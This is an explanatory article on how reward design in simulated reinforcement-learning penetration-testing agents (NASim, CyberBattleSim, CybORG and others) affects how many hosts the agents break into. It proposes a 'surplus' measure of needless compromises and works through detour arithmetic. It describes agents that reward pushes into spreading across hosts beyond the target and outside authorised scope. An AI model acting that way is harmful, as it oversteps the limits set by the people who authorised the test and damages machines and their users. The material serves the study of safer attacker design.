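# Reward design in reinforcement-learning penetration-testing agents and the hosts it leads them to attack

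## What does a simulated attacker do, and what is it rewarded for?

In a penetration test, an organisation asks security specialists to break into its computer network and report the weaknesses they used, so that administrators can repair them. The work is slow and skilled people are scarce, so researchers have long tried to automate it. Some use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions in a simulated network and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, the agent settles on whatever behaviour collects the most reward, which may not be what its designers intended.

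The reward values affect which machines the agent attacks. An agent whose target is a single database may break into only the two machines it must go through to reach it, or into thirty because it is rewarded for each one.

### Hosts, subnets and break-ins

A host is one machine on a network, simulated or real. Administrators group hosts into subnets, smaller networks whose members can communicate freely. Firewalls between subnets allow some kinds of traffic and block the rest. A typical company has a public subnet for its web server, one or more subnets of staff computers, and a shielded subnet for the machines that hold its valuable data.

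The attacker starts outside the network with little information about it. It can scan a host to learn facts such as its operating system, or scan a subnet to list its hosts. An exploit uses a flaw in a program on a host to gain control of that host. User access gives the attacker the limited rights of an ordinary account, while root access gives it the full rights of an administrator. Moving from user access to root access is called privilege escalation. An attacker compromises a host by gaining control of it, though studies differ on whether user access is enough.

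Firewalls keep outsiders away from most of the network, so the attacker usually has to pivot, reaching one host through another it already controls. It therefore can't avoid breaking into some machines of no interest.

In a simulator, an exploit is little more than an entry listing a target, a penalty for using it, a chance of success and a result, and no attack code runs.

### The learning loop

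In reinforcement learning, an agent starts in a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state, repeating this until the attempt (an episode) ends. In Schwartz (2018), *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that much of this field builds on, the state records whether the agent has compromised each host, whether it can reach that host, and which services (programs open to the network) it has found there. The agent can aim any available scan or exploit at any host. Each service on each host is present, absent or still unknown, so sixteen hosts with five possible services already allow 3⁸⁰ (roughly 10³⁸) combinations, and an agent visits only a tiny fraction of them.

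The rule by which the agent picks its next action is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the value used in Schwartz's experiments, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its full value.

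Schwartz's agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose only capturing the database gives a reward. At first, only the action that captures it gets a high estimate. On later attempts, the action before that one leads to a state with a high estimate, so its own estimate rises, and so on back to the first break-in. The agent learns to rate capturing a web server highly, even though this gives no reward itself, because the server lies on the way to the database. More recent studies mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly but maximises the same quantity.

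In many of these simulations, the agent sees only what its own actions have revealed of the true state, a condition called partial observability. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) limited each observation to the result of the latest action, so the agent lost earlier findings unless it had some way of storing them. Agents with a running record of past scans learned fastest and scored highest. Other simulators reveal more. NASim, the simulator that grew out of Schwartz's thesis, includes the address of every host in the agent's list of actions even in its partially observable mode, as NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* acknowledges.

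### One episode, added up

The basic reward in NASim (the Network Attack Simulator) is short enough to state in a line:

R = value of newly compromised hosts − cost of the action

The agent receives a host's value once, when it first gains the required access. The action cost is a small fixed amount subtracted for each scan, exploit or privilege escalation. Schwartz left its meaning open, so it can represent time, money, skill or the noise an action makes. The scenario's target hosts are called sensitive hosts. Under the current rules in NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios*, the agent receives a sensitive host's value when it gains root access on that host, and any other host is worth 0 unless the designer sets another value. With those defaults the reward is objective-only, meaning that only target hosts add to it and every action subtracts from it.

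An example network has four hosts: a web server that faces the internet, two office computers in a subnet behind it, and a database server behind that subnet. The firewalls allow only the office subnet to reach the database server, which is the only sensitive host and carries a reward of 100. Each action subtracts 1 from the total reward and, to keep the arithmetic simple, always succeeds.

| Step | Action | Reward | Running total |
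|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan the web server | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Exploit the web server (root access) | 0 − 1 = −1 | −2 |
| 3 | Scan from the web server for further hosts | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | Scan the first office computer | −1 | −4 |
| 5 | Exploit the first office computer (root access) | 0 − 1 = −1 | −5 |
| 6 | Scan from there for further hosts | −1 | −6 |
| 7 | Scan the database server | −1 | −7 |
| 8 | Exploit the database server (user access) | −1 | −8 |
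| 9 | Escalate to root access on the database server | 100 − 1 = 99 | 91 |

The agent compromised three hosts, the minimum needed. If it had also scanned and exploited the second office computer, its total reward would have been 89. With discounting, the detour lowers the return further because it also delays the large reward. At γ = 0.99, the nine-step return is 83.6 and the eleven-step return is 80.0.

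If each office computer is now worth 10, the agent receives a per-compromise reward, which is given for captured hosts whether or not they are targets. Without discounting, the direct route scores 101 and the route with the detour scores 109. The best policy therefore changes from three break-ins to four, even though the network and the target are the same as before.

Schwartz's own test networks were larger, with sixteen hosts, two targets worth 10 each and a penalty of 1 per action. An agent had to exploit at least three hosts, so the best possible score was 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. A trained deep Q-learning agent (one that estimates Q with a neural network) scored 17 in its best run on the simplest network. An agent that picked its actions at random also captured both targets on that network in 97% of its runs, but its best score was −49. The reward thus separated efficient attacks from inefficient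 ones very well, but it is a poorer measure of how many hosts an agent took, because a score of 16 could reflect an extra scan, a failed exploit or a fourth exploited host.

### Four simulators

Jonathon Schwartz built NASim for an honours thesis at the University of Queensland, supervised by Hanna Kurniawati, and released the thesis as a preprint in 2019. NASim models a network of subnets, firewalls and vulnerable hosts for training and testing attackers. Its main attraction was speed. The slowest configuration Schwartz tested ran about 17,000 actions a second, while a pair of virtual machines ran about four scans a second and took several seconds to run a single exploit. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), who rewrote NASim to run much faster, still describe it in *NASimJax* as the most widely adopted simulator of its kind.

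*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), from the Czech Technical University in Prague, joins a modified NASim to an emulator, a set of virtual machines running real operating systems, where an attacker trained in simulation can be tested. It has no defender. The agent receives a small penalty for each step and a reward for gaining privileged access to a sensitive host, and it must decide when to stop.

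Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in April 2021. It simulates what happens after the first breach, when an intruder who controls one machine moves to others. In *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), Microsoft describes it as research to help defenders, but the agents that learn in it are attackers, and the defender follows fixed probabilities. The attacker earns a reward for each machine it takes over, and the reward is larger for a database server than for a test machine.

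Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group built CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, for both attackers and defenders (Baillie, Standen and colleagues, 2020, *CybORG*), and its early tests trained attackers. One of these tests gave the agent a large reward for full control of an internal host and moderate rewards for user access to that host and to a gateway beside it, and did not penalise actions (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021, *CybORG*). CybORG has since become better known for training defenders, largely through the CAGE challenges, public competitions in which entrants submit a defender to face scripted attackers (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*).

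### Two meanings of "exploration"

Writers on this subject use "exploration" for two different things. In reinforcement learning it means trying varied actions during training in order to find out what pays. In network security it tends to mean moving through a network and getting into more of it. Microsoft's account of CyberBattleSim uses the word both ways. The terms training exploration and network spread keep them apart, where network spread is the number of hosts that the trained agent breaks into when someone runs it. ("Exploitation" has the same trouble: to a learning theorist it means choosing the action with the best record so far.)

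Training exploration is usually a setting of the learning method. Two of Schwartz's three agents picked a random action with probability ε and the best-rated action otherwise. The value of ε started at 1.0, so every action was random, and fell gradually towards 0.05. In its early episodes, such an agent acts almost at random across the simulated network. Only the two targets carried a reward, though, and despite the heavy exploration in training, the policy that scored best went through only three of the sixteen hosts.

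In CyberBattleSim, by contrast, the attacker is rewarded for every machine it takes over, so a policy that follows the best strategy spreads as far as the network allows. In Microsoft's small example network, that strategy takes over the entire network in about 20 actions, none of them random. A random agent ran for about 500 steps on the same network, and many of its attempts failed.

A reward can increase network spread without increasing training exploration, or the reverse, because the two depend on different things. Network spread depends mainly on which finished policy the reward ranks highest. Training exploration depends on how the agent searches, which is determined partly by settings such as ε and partly by how soon the agent receives useful feedback. If only the database is rewarded, the agent gets no encouragement until it has stumbled through a whole chain of break-ins, so it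 needs a great deal of trial and error. Rewarding every host gives feedback from the first capture. That should reduce the trial and error needed, but it also teaches the agent to take every host whose value exceeds the penalty for the actions needed to break in.

Schwartz left the exploration rate, ε, at 0.05 when testing the trained agents, partly to stop them from getting stuck, so about one action in twenty was still random. A one-off break-in during such a test may therefore come from random exploration rather than from what the agent learned to prefer.

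### Why needless break-ins matter

A needless compromise is the compromise of a host beyond the smallest set that would have been enough to reach the goal. In the four-host example, compromising the second office computer lost the agent two points out of 91. On a real network, somebody works at that computer. Exploits can crash the programs they attack, and control of a machine gives the attacker access to whatever its user keeps there. Some designers consider such harm when they set penalties for actions. Simon, Libin and Mees subtract 3 for an exploit and 1 for a scan, in part because an exploit is more likely to disrupt a system, and Baillie and colleagues suggest that an action's penalty could represent its negative impact on the environment. But the penalty is only one term in the total reward, so a large enough host value outweighs it.

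Permission separates a penetration test from a crime, and it covers only the test's scope, which is the set of hosts and actions that the client has authorised. The scope may well exclude machines that are easy to reach, such as those of a supplier or a customer. The basic NASim reward has no term for scope. A host outside the scope and a worthless host inside it are both worth 0, and the agent receives the same penalty for breaking into either. A designer can give an out-of-scope host a negative value, an option NASim offers for decoy machines, but has to remember to do so for each host. Scope is also separate from need, since a break-in may be legal but unnecessary, and the only route to a target may run through a machine that the tester has no right to touch.

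Finally, whoever runs an agent needs to be able to predict what it will do, and the reward alone is a weak basis for that. Simon, Libin and Mees trained several kinds of agent under one reward. Three of them captured both targets in about 15 to 20 steps on average, so they looked much alike on the usual charts. But one scanned hosts before choosing a fitting exploit, while another had not learned to scan and tried exploits one after another until something worked. Performance also depended on the networks used for training. When the best design trained on four fixed networks, it averaged a reward of 195 on those four but failed badly on a hundred new ones. When it trained on a newly generated network in every episode, it averaged 167 on both familiar and unfamiliar networks.

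## When is breaking into a host needless, and how can it be counted?

Comparing rewards by the needless break-ins they produce requires a goal defined separately from the reward. If the goal were to collect reward, no host that adds to the reward could be needless. Here the goal is a list of target hosts, with the access (user or root) that the attacker must gain on each.

Sensitive hosts are easy to confuse with hosts that have a non-zero value. NASim's *Environment* defines the goal as compromising all sensitive hosts, while *Network Attack Simulator* (Schwartz, 2023) describes the goal of a small demonstration network as compromising every host with a non-zero value. Only the sensitive hosts in that network have a non-zero value, so the descriptions agree. But in the networks of Simon and colleagues, an ordinary host is worth 5 and a sensitive host 100. If every host with a non-zero value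 were a target, no break-in on those networks would count as needless.

### The smallest sufficient set

A set of hosts is sufficient if an attacker starting outside the network could take those hosts and no others, in some order, and finish with the required access on every target. The attacker must be able to reach each host from outside or from a host it has already taken, and must have an exploit for a service that the firewalls let through. A network usually has several sufficient sets. Let m be the number of hosts in the smallest one, and |C| the number of hosts the attacker actually compromised. For a run that reaches the goal:

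surplus = |C| − m

surplus share = (|C| − m) / |C|

In an example network of eight hosts, a web server faces the internet, five office computers sit behind it, and a file server and a database server are in a shielded subnet that only the office computers can reach. The target is the database server, which holds the customer records. The attacker needs the web server, any one office computer and the database server, so m = 3. If the attacker breaks into six hosts, the surplus is 6 − 3 = 3 and the share is 3/6, or one half.

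The formula only counts the needless break-ins. To identify them, let d be the smallest number of further break-ins needed to complete the goal from the attacker's current position. It starts at m and ends at 0. Each break-in either lowers d by 1 or leaves it unchanged. It can't lower d by 2, because the earlier value of d would then not have been the smallest number needed. So exactly m break-ins lower d, and the rest are needless.

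| Break-in | d before | d after | Use to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 3 | 2 | Stepping stone |
| Office computer A | 2 | 1 | Stepping stone |
| File server | 1 | 1 | Showed that the records were elsewhere |
| Office computer B | 1 | 1 | None |
| Office computer C | 1 | 1 | None |
| Database server | 1 | 0 | Target |

Counting the break-ins still needed, d, also handles runs that stop early. By the simple formula, |C| − m, an attacker that stopped after the web server would have a surplus of 1 − 3 = −2, which makes no sense. Adding d gives |C| + d − m, or 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

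### Hindsight and foresight

Calculating d requires the full map of the network, which the attacker seldom has. If the attacker in this example knew only that the records were on one of the two shielded servers, breaking into the file server was a reasonable guess that turned out wrong. If both servers were equally likely to hold the records, even the best attacker would average half a needless break-in on this network.

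In NASim, too, an agent has to break into a host to learn its value. Since version 0.9.0, released in December 2021, the agent sees the value once it gains any level of access to the host, according to NASim's *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator’s documentation!*. This change lets agents learn whether getting root access is worth the time.

Before the attacker broke into office computers B and C, it already had a foothold in the office subnet and knew where the records were. A break-in is needless in hindsight if it leaves d unchanged on the real network. The attacker could have foreseen that it was needless if d would have stayed the same on every network consistent with its observations so far, and if it could learn nothing from controlling the host that would change its next moves. In the example, the hindsight count is three and the foreseeable count is two.

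The hindsight count is easy to compute in a simulator, but it partly measures luck, so the evaluator needs to average it over many runs. The foreseeable count is a fairer measure of what the agent has learned, but it is much harder to compute because they have to work out which networks the agent could not yet rule out.

### Hard cases

The formula treats two equally short routes alike because it uses the size of the smallest set of hosts, not which hosts are in it. An evaluator who picked one shortest route in advance and counted every host off it as needless would wrongly penalize an attacker that took the other. If the attacker takes both routes, the surplus includes whichever host it broke into second.

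Needless break-ins are harder to define when the attacker takes a longer route than necessary. *HARMer* (2020), which describes a tool for planning automated attacks, lists routes of three and of four hosts to the same target. An attacker on a four-host route has a surplus of one host, even if it used each host to reach the next. "Needless" then means that the route was longer than it had to be, even though the attacker needed every host on the route it chose.

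With several targets, the evaluator has to find m for all of them together. Suppose an attacker can reach target X through host A or B, and target Y through B or C. Each target on its own takes two hosts, for a total of four, but going through B captures both targets with three. An evaluator who used four as the baseline would miss one needless break-in. Finding the smallest set of hosts is a version of the Steiner tree problem, which is hard on large networks, but with sixteen hosts a computer can check all 65,536 subsets.

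Scanning a host without entering it adds nothing to the surplus, and neither does a failed exploit, though a study concerned with damage should record failed exploits separately. The study also has to define what level of access counts as compromise. Simon and colleagues require root access for a subnet scan, so an attacker in their networks may need root access on a stepping stone before it is useful.

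Finally, the route with the fewest hosts may do the most harm. Say one route to a target goes through a hospital's patient-monitoring server and another through two spare office computers. The count favours the server. An evaluator who cares about harm can give each host h a weight w(h) and compute

surplus harm = Σ w(h) over compromised hosts − M

where M is the smallest total weight of any sufficient set. With weights of 10 for the server, 1 for each office computer and 5 for the target, the server route has a surplus of zero but a surplus harm of 15 − 7 = 8. For the office route the figures are one and zero. *HARMer* recommends the opposite preference: among equally short routes, its planner should pick the one with the highest risk, since its purpose is to find the most dangerous attack.

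### What studies report instead

Most studies report return, the number of steps and whether the attacker succeeded, none of which is enough to calculate the surplus. In the two invented episodes below, the attacker is on the eight-host network, the database server is worth a reward of 100, each action subtracts 1, and one successful exploit gives root access.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
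| Scans | 7 | 6 |
| Failed exploits | 2 | 0 |
| Successful exploits, one per host | 3 | 6 |
| Total actions | 12 | 12 |
| Return, undiscounted | 88 | 88 |
| Targets captured | 1 | 1 |
| Surplus | 0 | 3 |

If both attackers capture the database server with their last action, each receives eleven rewards of −1 followed by one of 99. Because the sequences are identical, the returns are equal with any discount factor, and the rewards don't train a learning algorithm to favor either episode. Simon and colleagues subtract 3 for an exploit and 1 for a scan, which would make the returns 78 and 76.

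*DYNAS* (2026) trains attackers in simulated networks and reports reward per step, return, episode length and the number of distinct sensitive hosts captured. It also estimates that sweeping a whole network would take S + 2H + 3.5N actions, for S subnets, H hosts and N sensitive hosts. Its evaluation does not count break-ins on ordinary hosts. Simon and colleagues came closer to such a count by recording each action and whether it succeeded over 50 episodes per agent. They used these records to compare types of action, but the same records could be used to count the hosts taken.

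Other papers count more break-ins as a better result. *xOffense* (2025), a penetration-testing system built on language models, divides the number of machines it compromised by the total number in the test. Every machine is a target, so no break-in can count as needless. *GAIL-PT* (2022) counts successful exploits of different services on a single practice machine and treats a higher count as more effective testing.

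Reti, Elzer and colleagues (2023) recorded one kind of wrong host in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*. They added honeypots, decoy machines that no attacker should want, to NASim networks with three targets and either 10 or 50 ordinary hosts. Their scripted attackers lost as soon as they took a honeypot, so for each run they recorded only whether the attacker took one. The resulting win rate is not a substitute for surplus, because it can stay the same however many ordinary hosts an attacker takes. For an attacker that takes hosts in random order, the chance of reaching one of three targets before either of two honeypots is 3/5, whether it takes none of the ordinary hosts on the way or all 50.

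*Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain* (Huang, Cody and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct count. Its agent had to discover all the services on a target host while avoiding hosts that were probably well defended. For one target, the paper's table lists six hosts at the lowest penalty setting and two at the highest. If two were enough, at least four of the six were unnecessary.

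That figure should be read with caution, however. The table's caption describes hosts "explored", but the discussion treats some of them as hosts the agent controlled. The text and the table also disagree about the result at a penalty scale of 3. In the text, the agent takes two high-penalty hosts where one would have been enough, but the table lists only one. More importantly, the reward encouraged the extra hosts. The agent received 1 point for each service it discovered, and a warm-up phase added further hosts to its goal, though fewer as the penalty rose. The extra hosts were therefore needed for the agent's goal in training, even though they were unnecessary for the named target.

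No known study reports the surplus. ScopeBench, a benchmark for language-model attackers, counts scope violations, which is a different quantity.

### Could NASim supply the baseline?

*Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) lists the shortest path to a target, the number of paths and the mean path length among the established measures of how exposed a network is. NASim has a similar function, get_minimum_hops, which according to its documentation returns the minimum number of hosts an attacker must traverse to reach all sensitive hosts. Until May 2023 it was called get_minimum_actions, which was misleading because scans and failed exploits are actions too.

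The description fits m, but there are two reasons to check the function before relying on it. The first is that the documentation treats network hops and hosts as the same thing. If three targets share the last subnet in a chain of three, the attacker enters a new subnet three times but must break into five hosts. If the function returned 3, an attacker that broke into only those five hosts would be given a surplus of two.

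Firewalls can also make an attacker need more hosts than the network map suggests. A related NASim function, which estimates the highest possible score, assumes that an attacker can exploit each target from any connected subnet, though the documentation says this may be false. In NASim's "tiny" scenario, the public subnet connects to both private subnets on the map, but a firewall blocks all traffic from it to one of them. Both private hosts are targets, so the attacker needs all three hosts anyway. If the blocked host were the only target, counting from the map would give two hosts, but the attacker would have to take three because of the firewall.

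The example in NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* could go wrong in the same way. It has five hosts, and the map suggests that an attacker can get both targets by taking three of them: the public server, the sensitive server and one user machine. If the firewalls blocked the only service through which that user machine is vulnerable, the attacker would first have to take one of the machine's neighbours and would need four hosts in total.

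A search over the actual firewall rules and exploits avoids both problems, and a simulator already has this information. A wrong baseline matters less when all the agents attack the same network. If one agent breaks into seven hosts and another into four, their surpluses differ by three whatever the baseline m is. Only the surplus share and comparisons between different networks depend on getting m right.

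### Learned, brute-force and random attackers

Fragkos and Jones (2026), of Sandia National Laboratories, provide a useful test of these definitions in *Hacking Distributed Energy Resource Power Plant Infrastructure using Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled a solar power plant in NASim with five hosts: a public-facing server, a controller, and three sensitive devices in their own subnet. Two attackers used reinforcement learning, one with a deep Q-network and the other with Deep SARSA, a similar method that updates its estimates using the action it actually takes next. A brute-force attacker tried every possible action in order, and a random attacker chose actions at random. Each successful service or process scan earned 50 and each privilege escalation 100, while every action subtracted between 1 and 3.

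| Task | Learned attackers | Brute force | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a subnet | 2 actions | 52 | 12 |
| Scan services and processes on the three devices | 22–28 | over 200 | over 200 |
| Gain root access on the three devices | within 25 | about 188 | over 400 |

On the last task, the learned attackers collected more than 600 points, brute force about 425 and the random attacker 105. The learned attackers were clearly more efficient, but these results don't show whether any attacker broke into hosts needlessly. Fragkos and Jones don't report how many hosts each attacker took, but their firewall table shows that the root-access task requires all five. The internet connects only to the public server, that server can reach the controller but not the devices, and only the controller can reach the devices. Every attacker that finished, including the random one, therefore had a surplus of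 zero. Surplus is possible only in a network with more hosts than the task requires. In Schwartz's sixteen-host networks, where three are enough, an attacker can take up to thirteen more than it needs.

Fragkos and Jones also say the exploits the learned attackers used in the scanning task were unnecessary. With the network fully visible, the deep Q-network attempted nine exploits and Deep SARSA attempted six. But in the version of NASim that Simon and colleagues describe, a process scan requires user access to the host. If the same rule applied here, each attacker needed at least five successful exploits, one for each host, and Deep SARSA made only one more attempt than that minimum.

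In the subnet-scanning task, an attacker could break into more hosts than it needed to. The learned attackers finished in two actions without touching the other subnets, so they broke into at most the public server. The brute-force attacker took 52 actions and could have broken into several more hosts, but the published figures give only its number of actions and its rewards, not which hosts it broke into.

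## Does paying only for valuable hosts keep an attacker on its route?

Rewarding only valuable hosts usually keeps an attacker on its route. Under an objective-only reward, a break-in that brings the attacker no closer to a target loses points and delays the main reward, so the best policy leaves it out. The same break-in can gain more points than it loses if the attacker is rewarded for every compromise. The outcome depends on a few numbers in the scenario, and a small change to one of them can turn an attacker that takes three hosts into one that takes every host it can reach.

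### Host values in NASim

NASim users can write a network by hand in a scenario file or have a generator produce one. The two methods have different defaults.

In a NASim scenario file, the attacker receives a sensitive host's value when it gains root access, and an ordinary host has a value of 0 by default. If the designer gives an ordinary host a value, NASim's guide to scenario files states the same rule for receiving it, which suggests that the attacker needs root access there too. In the "tiny" scenario, two of the three hosts have a value of 100 each. The only exploit gives user access, so the attacker has to escalate its privileges on one of those two hosts before it receives any value.

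An episode ends when the attacker has compromised all the sensitive hosts. It also ends at the step limit (1,000 actions in "tiny"), which counts as a failure. The attacker can't attack other hosts after compromising the last sensitive one, so it has to make any detour before then, which delays the main reward.

The generator's default values are different. According to NASim's *Scenario Generator*, an agent gains 10 points for a sensitive host, 1 for an ordinary host and 1 for discovering a host, and loses 1 for each action. This rewards every compromise, but only weakly for ordinary hosts, since even if a single exploit gives root access, that action cancels the host's 1 point. The discovery reward is more likely to draw an attacker off its route. Suppose the attacker uses an exploit, a privilege escalation and a subnet scan on a side host. It loses 3 points for the actions and gains 1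 for the host and 1 for each new host the scan finds, so it gains overall if the scan finds at least three.

Published scores can show which rule a benchmark follows. NASim's *Benchmark Scenarios* lists the average number of steps and the average total reward for an attacker that acts at random. Every action in "tiny" subtracts 1 from the reward, so the points earned from hosts equal the steps plus the total reward. That sum is 108.02 + 91.98 = 200.00, exactly the value of the two targets. For "tiny-gen", the generated version, it is 86.56 + 116.43 = 202.99. The extra 3 points are consistent with small rewards for an ordinary host and for discoveries. Comparisons of attackers across the two networks therefore involve slightly different rewards.

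### When a detour pays

Suppose an attacker can go straight for its target or first take a side host that it doesn't need. The detour takes k actions, which cost c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₖ, and the last of them earns the host's value v. Let W be the return the attacker expects if it goes straight on. The detour pays when

γᵏ⁻¹v − (c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹cₖ) > (1 − γᵏ)W

The left side is the value of the host minus the cost of taking it. The right side is the reward the attacker loses by receiving all other rewards k steps later. Without discounting (γ = 1), the right side is zero, so the detour increases the attacker's total reward whenever the host's value exceeds the cost of taking it.

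In the networks of Simon and colleagues, an attacker earns 5 for an ordinary host and 100 for a sensitive one, and loses 1 for each scan and 3 for each exploit or privilege escalation. Suppose it is one action away from earning the 100, and the only other gains or losses left come from an optional detour to an ordinary host. If the detour takes one scan and one exploit that is certain to work, it earns a net 1 but delays the 100 by two steps. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the value of the 100 by about 2.0, so the detour loses about 1.0 overall. At γ = 0.999, the reduction is only 0.2, and the detour gains 0.8. If the detour also requires a privilege escalation, it loses at both discount factors.

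| Discount factor γ | Cost of delaying 100 by two steps | Net gain if user access is enough | Net gain if root access is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 5.9 | −5.0 | −10.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| 0.995 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |

These figures slightly overstate the benefit of the detour. Exploits in those networks succeed only 90% of the time, which raises the expected cost of a successful one from 3 to 3.33 and cuts the gain at γ = 0.999 from 0.8 to about 0.5. If the agent has not yet reached either target, the loss from the delay is up to twice as large.

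If user access is enough, the detour is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.995. Researchers usually choose γ to make training work, without considering side hosts. When Simon and colleagues tuned their algorithms, the best value was 0.97 for plain PPO and 0.999 for a version that also received its last few observations. Under the same reward, the first agent would have had a reason to skip the side host and the second a reason to take it. Simon and colleagues also picked the winning settings by undiscounted return, on which the detour scores 1 point higher whatever γ the agent trained with.

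Their paper is ambiguous about which column applies. The text describes the 5 points as a reward for gaining access, but the reward equation adds a host's value only after a successful privilege escalation. If the equation is right, a side host must be worth more than 7 points to justify a scan, an exploit and an escalation, and 5 points are too few at any discount factor. In that case, the reward is per-compromise in form but gives the attacker no reason to leave its route for another host.

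The 5-point reward on a stepping stone gives the attacker a reason to take more control of a host it has already entered. If the attacker has user access there, escalating subtracts 3 points and earns 5. At γ = 0.99, the one-step delay also reduces the value of the 100-point reward by 1. An escalation that is certain to succeed therefore gains 1 point, even where user access would have been enough to continue. The surplus defined earlier excludes this effect because it counts hosts regardless of the level of access on each.

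If one detour increases the attacker's return, similar detours usually do too, because a second side host with the same value and cost presents almost the same choice as the first. With ten such hosts and 5 points for user access, the best policy at γ = 0.999 takes all ten before the last target, while the best policy at γ = 0.99 takes none. The number of needless break-ins should therefore jump as host values rise past the break-even point. If the hosts differed in cost, the number would rise in smaller steps.

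Raising the target's value is a less reliable way to keep an attacker on its route. The example in NASim's scenario guide has two targets worth 1,000 each. With the costs used above and one such target left, a side host would have to be worth about 24 to justify a two-step detour at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, any value above 4 would be enough, because the attacker collects the 1,000 either way.

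### Extra hosts under an objective-only reward

If ordinary hosts carry no reward, the left side of the break-even rule is negative whenever actions have a cost, so no pure detour can increase the agent's return. Schwartz's results fit this. In the best run on the simplest sixteen-host network, the agent broke into only the three hosts it needed. But the reward favours the route with the lowest total action cost, which may not be the one with the fewest hosts.

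In one setting, NASim's generator draws each exploit's success probability from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose one route to the target goes through a single host whose exploit works 30% of the time, and another goes through two hosts whose exploits each work 90% of the time. If each attempt loses the attacker 1 point, the first route loses 1/0.3 = 3.3 points on average and the second 2/0.9 = 2.2. An attacker that earns nothing from the intermediate hosts will still take the route that breaks into two of them instead of one.

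An objective-only reward also needs an action cost or a discount factor below 1. Without either, a direct attack earns the same return as one that visits every host, provided both finish before the step limit, so training does not favor the direct attack. A security simulator documented by Stratosphere IPS has separate settings for the two parts. By default, the agent receives 100 for reaching its goal and −10 for failing, and the designer can also set a reward for each step. Because the 100 is attached to the goal rather than to individual hosts, the designer cannot turn it into a per-compromise reward by giving a value to the wrong machine.

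### When every host carries value

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) explains that the attacker's reward in CyberBattleSim depends on the type of action, its result and the value of the node, the simulator's term for a host. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of 100 for a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a Windows network.

Unequal host values mainly affect the order of attack. Discounting gives the attacker a reason to reach the domain controller early, but afterwards it still gains from taking every remaining node whose value exceeds the penalties for taking it. In NASim the episode would end once the attacker had all its targets, but if the episode continues, the attacker keeps spreading.

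An attacker that takes over the whole network under such a reward is following the optimal strategy its designers specified. If the goal is to own every node, no break-in is unnecessary. But if someone runs the same policy in a test with one target, every break-in outside the route to that target is needless, and the policy's training gave it no reason to stop after reaching the target.

Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment introduced an extended version, C-CyberBattleSim, in *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025). It builds its networks from real vulnerability databases and scanner output. Its reward is a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties:

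R = Σ (weight × bonus) − Σ (weight × penalty)

Some bonuses grow with the nodes the attacker owns, discovers or puts out of service. Others are fixed amounts for events such as gaining higher privileges or collecting data. The penalties cover the difficulty of an exploit, failed attempts, actions that a firewall blocks and pointless repeats, such as attacking a node the agent already owns. Which outcomes the reward favours depends on the threat model, for which C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* offers three options:

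| Threat model | Outcomes the reward favours | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Stolen credentials, movement to new nodes, higher privileges | The attacker has root access on every node it can reach and control |
| Disruption | Denial of service | The attacker has disrupted every reachable node that it can stop |
| Discovery | Finding nodes, collecting their data and sending it out | The attacker has found every reachable node and extracted its data |

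According to the training instructions for C-CyberBattleSim, the user picks a threat model with a single setting and can change the reward terms in a separate configuration file. The threat model affects what the attacker does to each host. Crashing a server benefits an attacker trained for disruption but not one trained for control. But in all three models the goal is full coverage, not a single target host. A designer who wanted a narrow attack would have to add a fourth threat model, which the simulator allows.

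C-CyberBattleSim also has a bonus for winning an episode and a penalty for losing one. Under the control model, the attacker wins by taking every reachable node, so the bonus depends on the last one. Suppose that node is worth 5, taking it subtracts 30 from the reward, and the bonus is 100. By the break-even rule for a single host, the attacker should leave the node alone, but with the bonus it gains 75 by taking it.

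A few simulators reward the attacker for as long as it holds a host. In *CyGym* (2025), the attacker's reward at each step includes a sum over all the devices it has compromised. CybORG is similar. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the defender loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary host, and 1 point for each server, on which the attacker has administrator access. The attacker gains from these losses. In the break-even rule, v is then the total reward the attacker can expect from the host over the rest of the episode. An ordinary host is worth up to 5 points with fifty turns left but only 0.5 with five left, so the reward favours early spread. The 10 points for disrupting the operational server are still worth more than most detours, since an ordinary host would take a hundred turns to earn as much.

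### Why designers reward every break-in

The most practical reason to reward every host is that it helps a new agent learn, by giving it useful feedback long before it has taken all the targets. NASim's random attacker needs about 502 actions on average to take all the targets on the eight-host "small" network, 1,371 on the sixteen-host "medium" network and more than 17,000 on one with 95 hosts.

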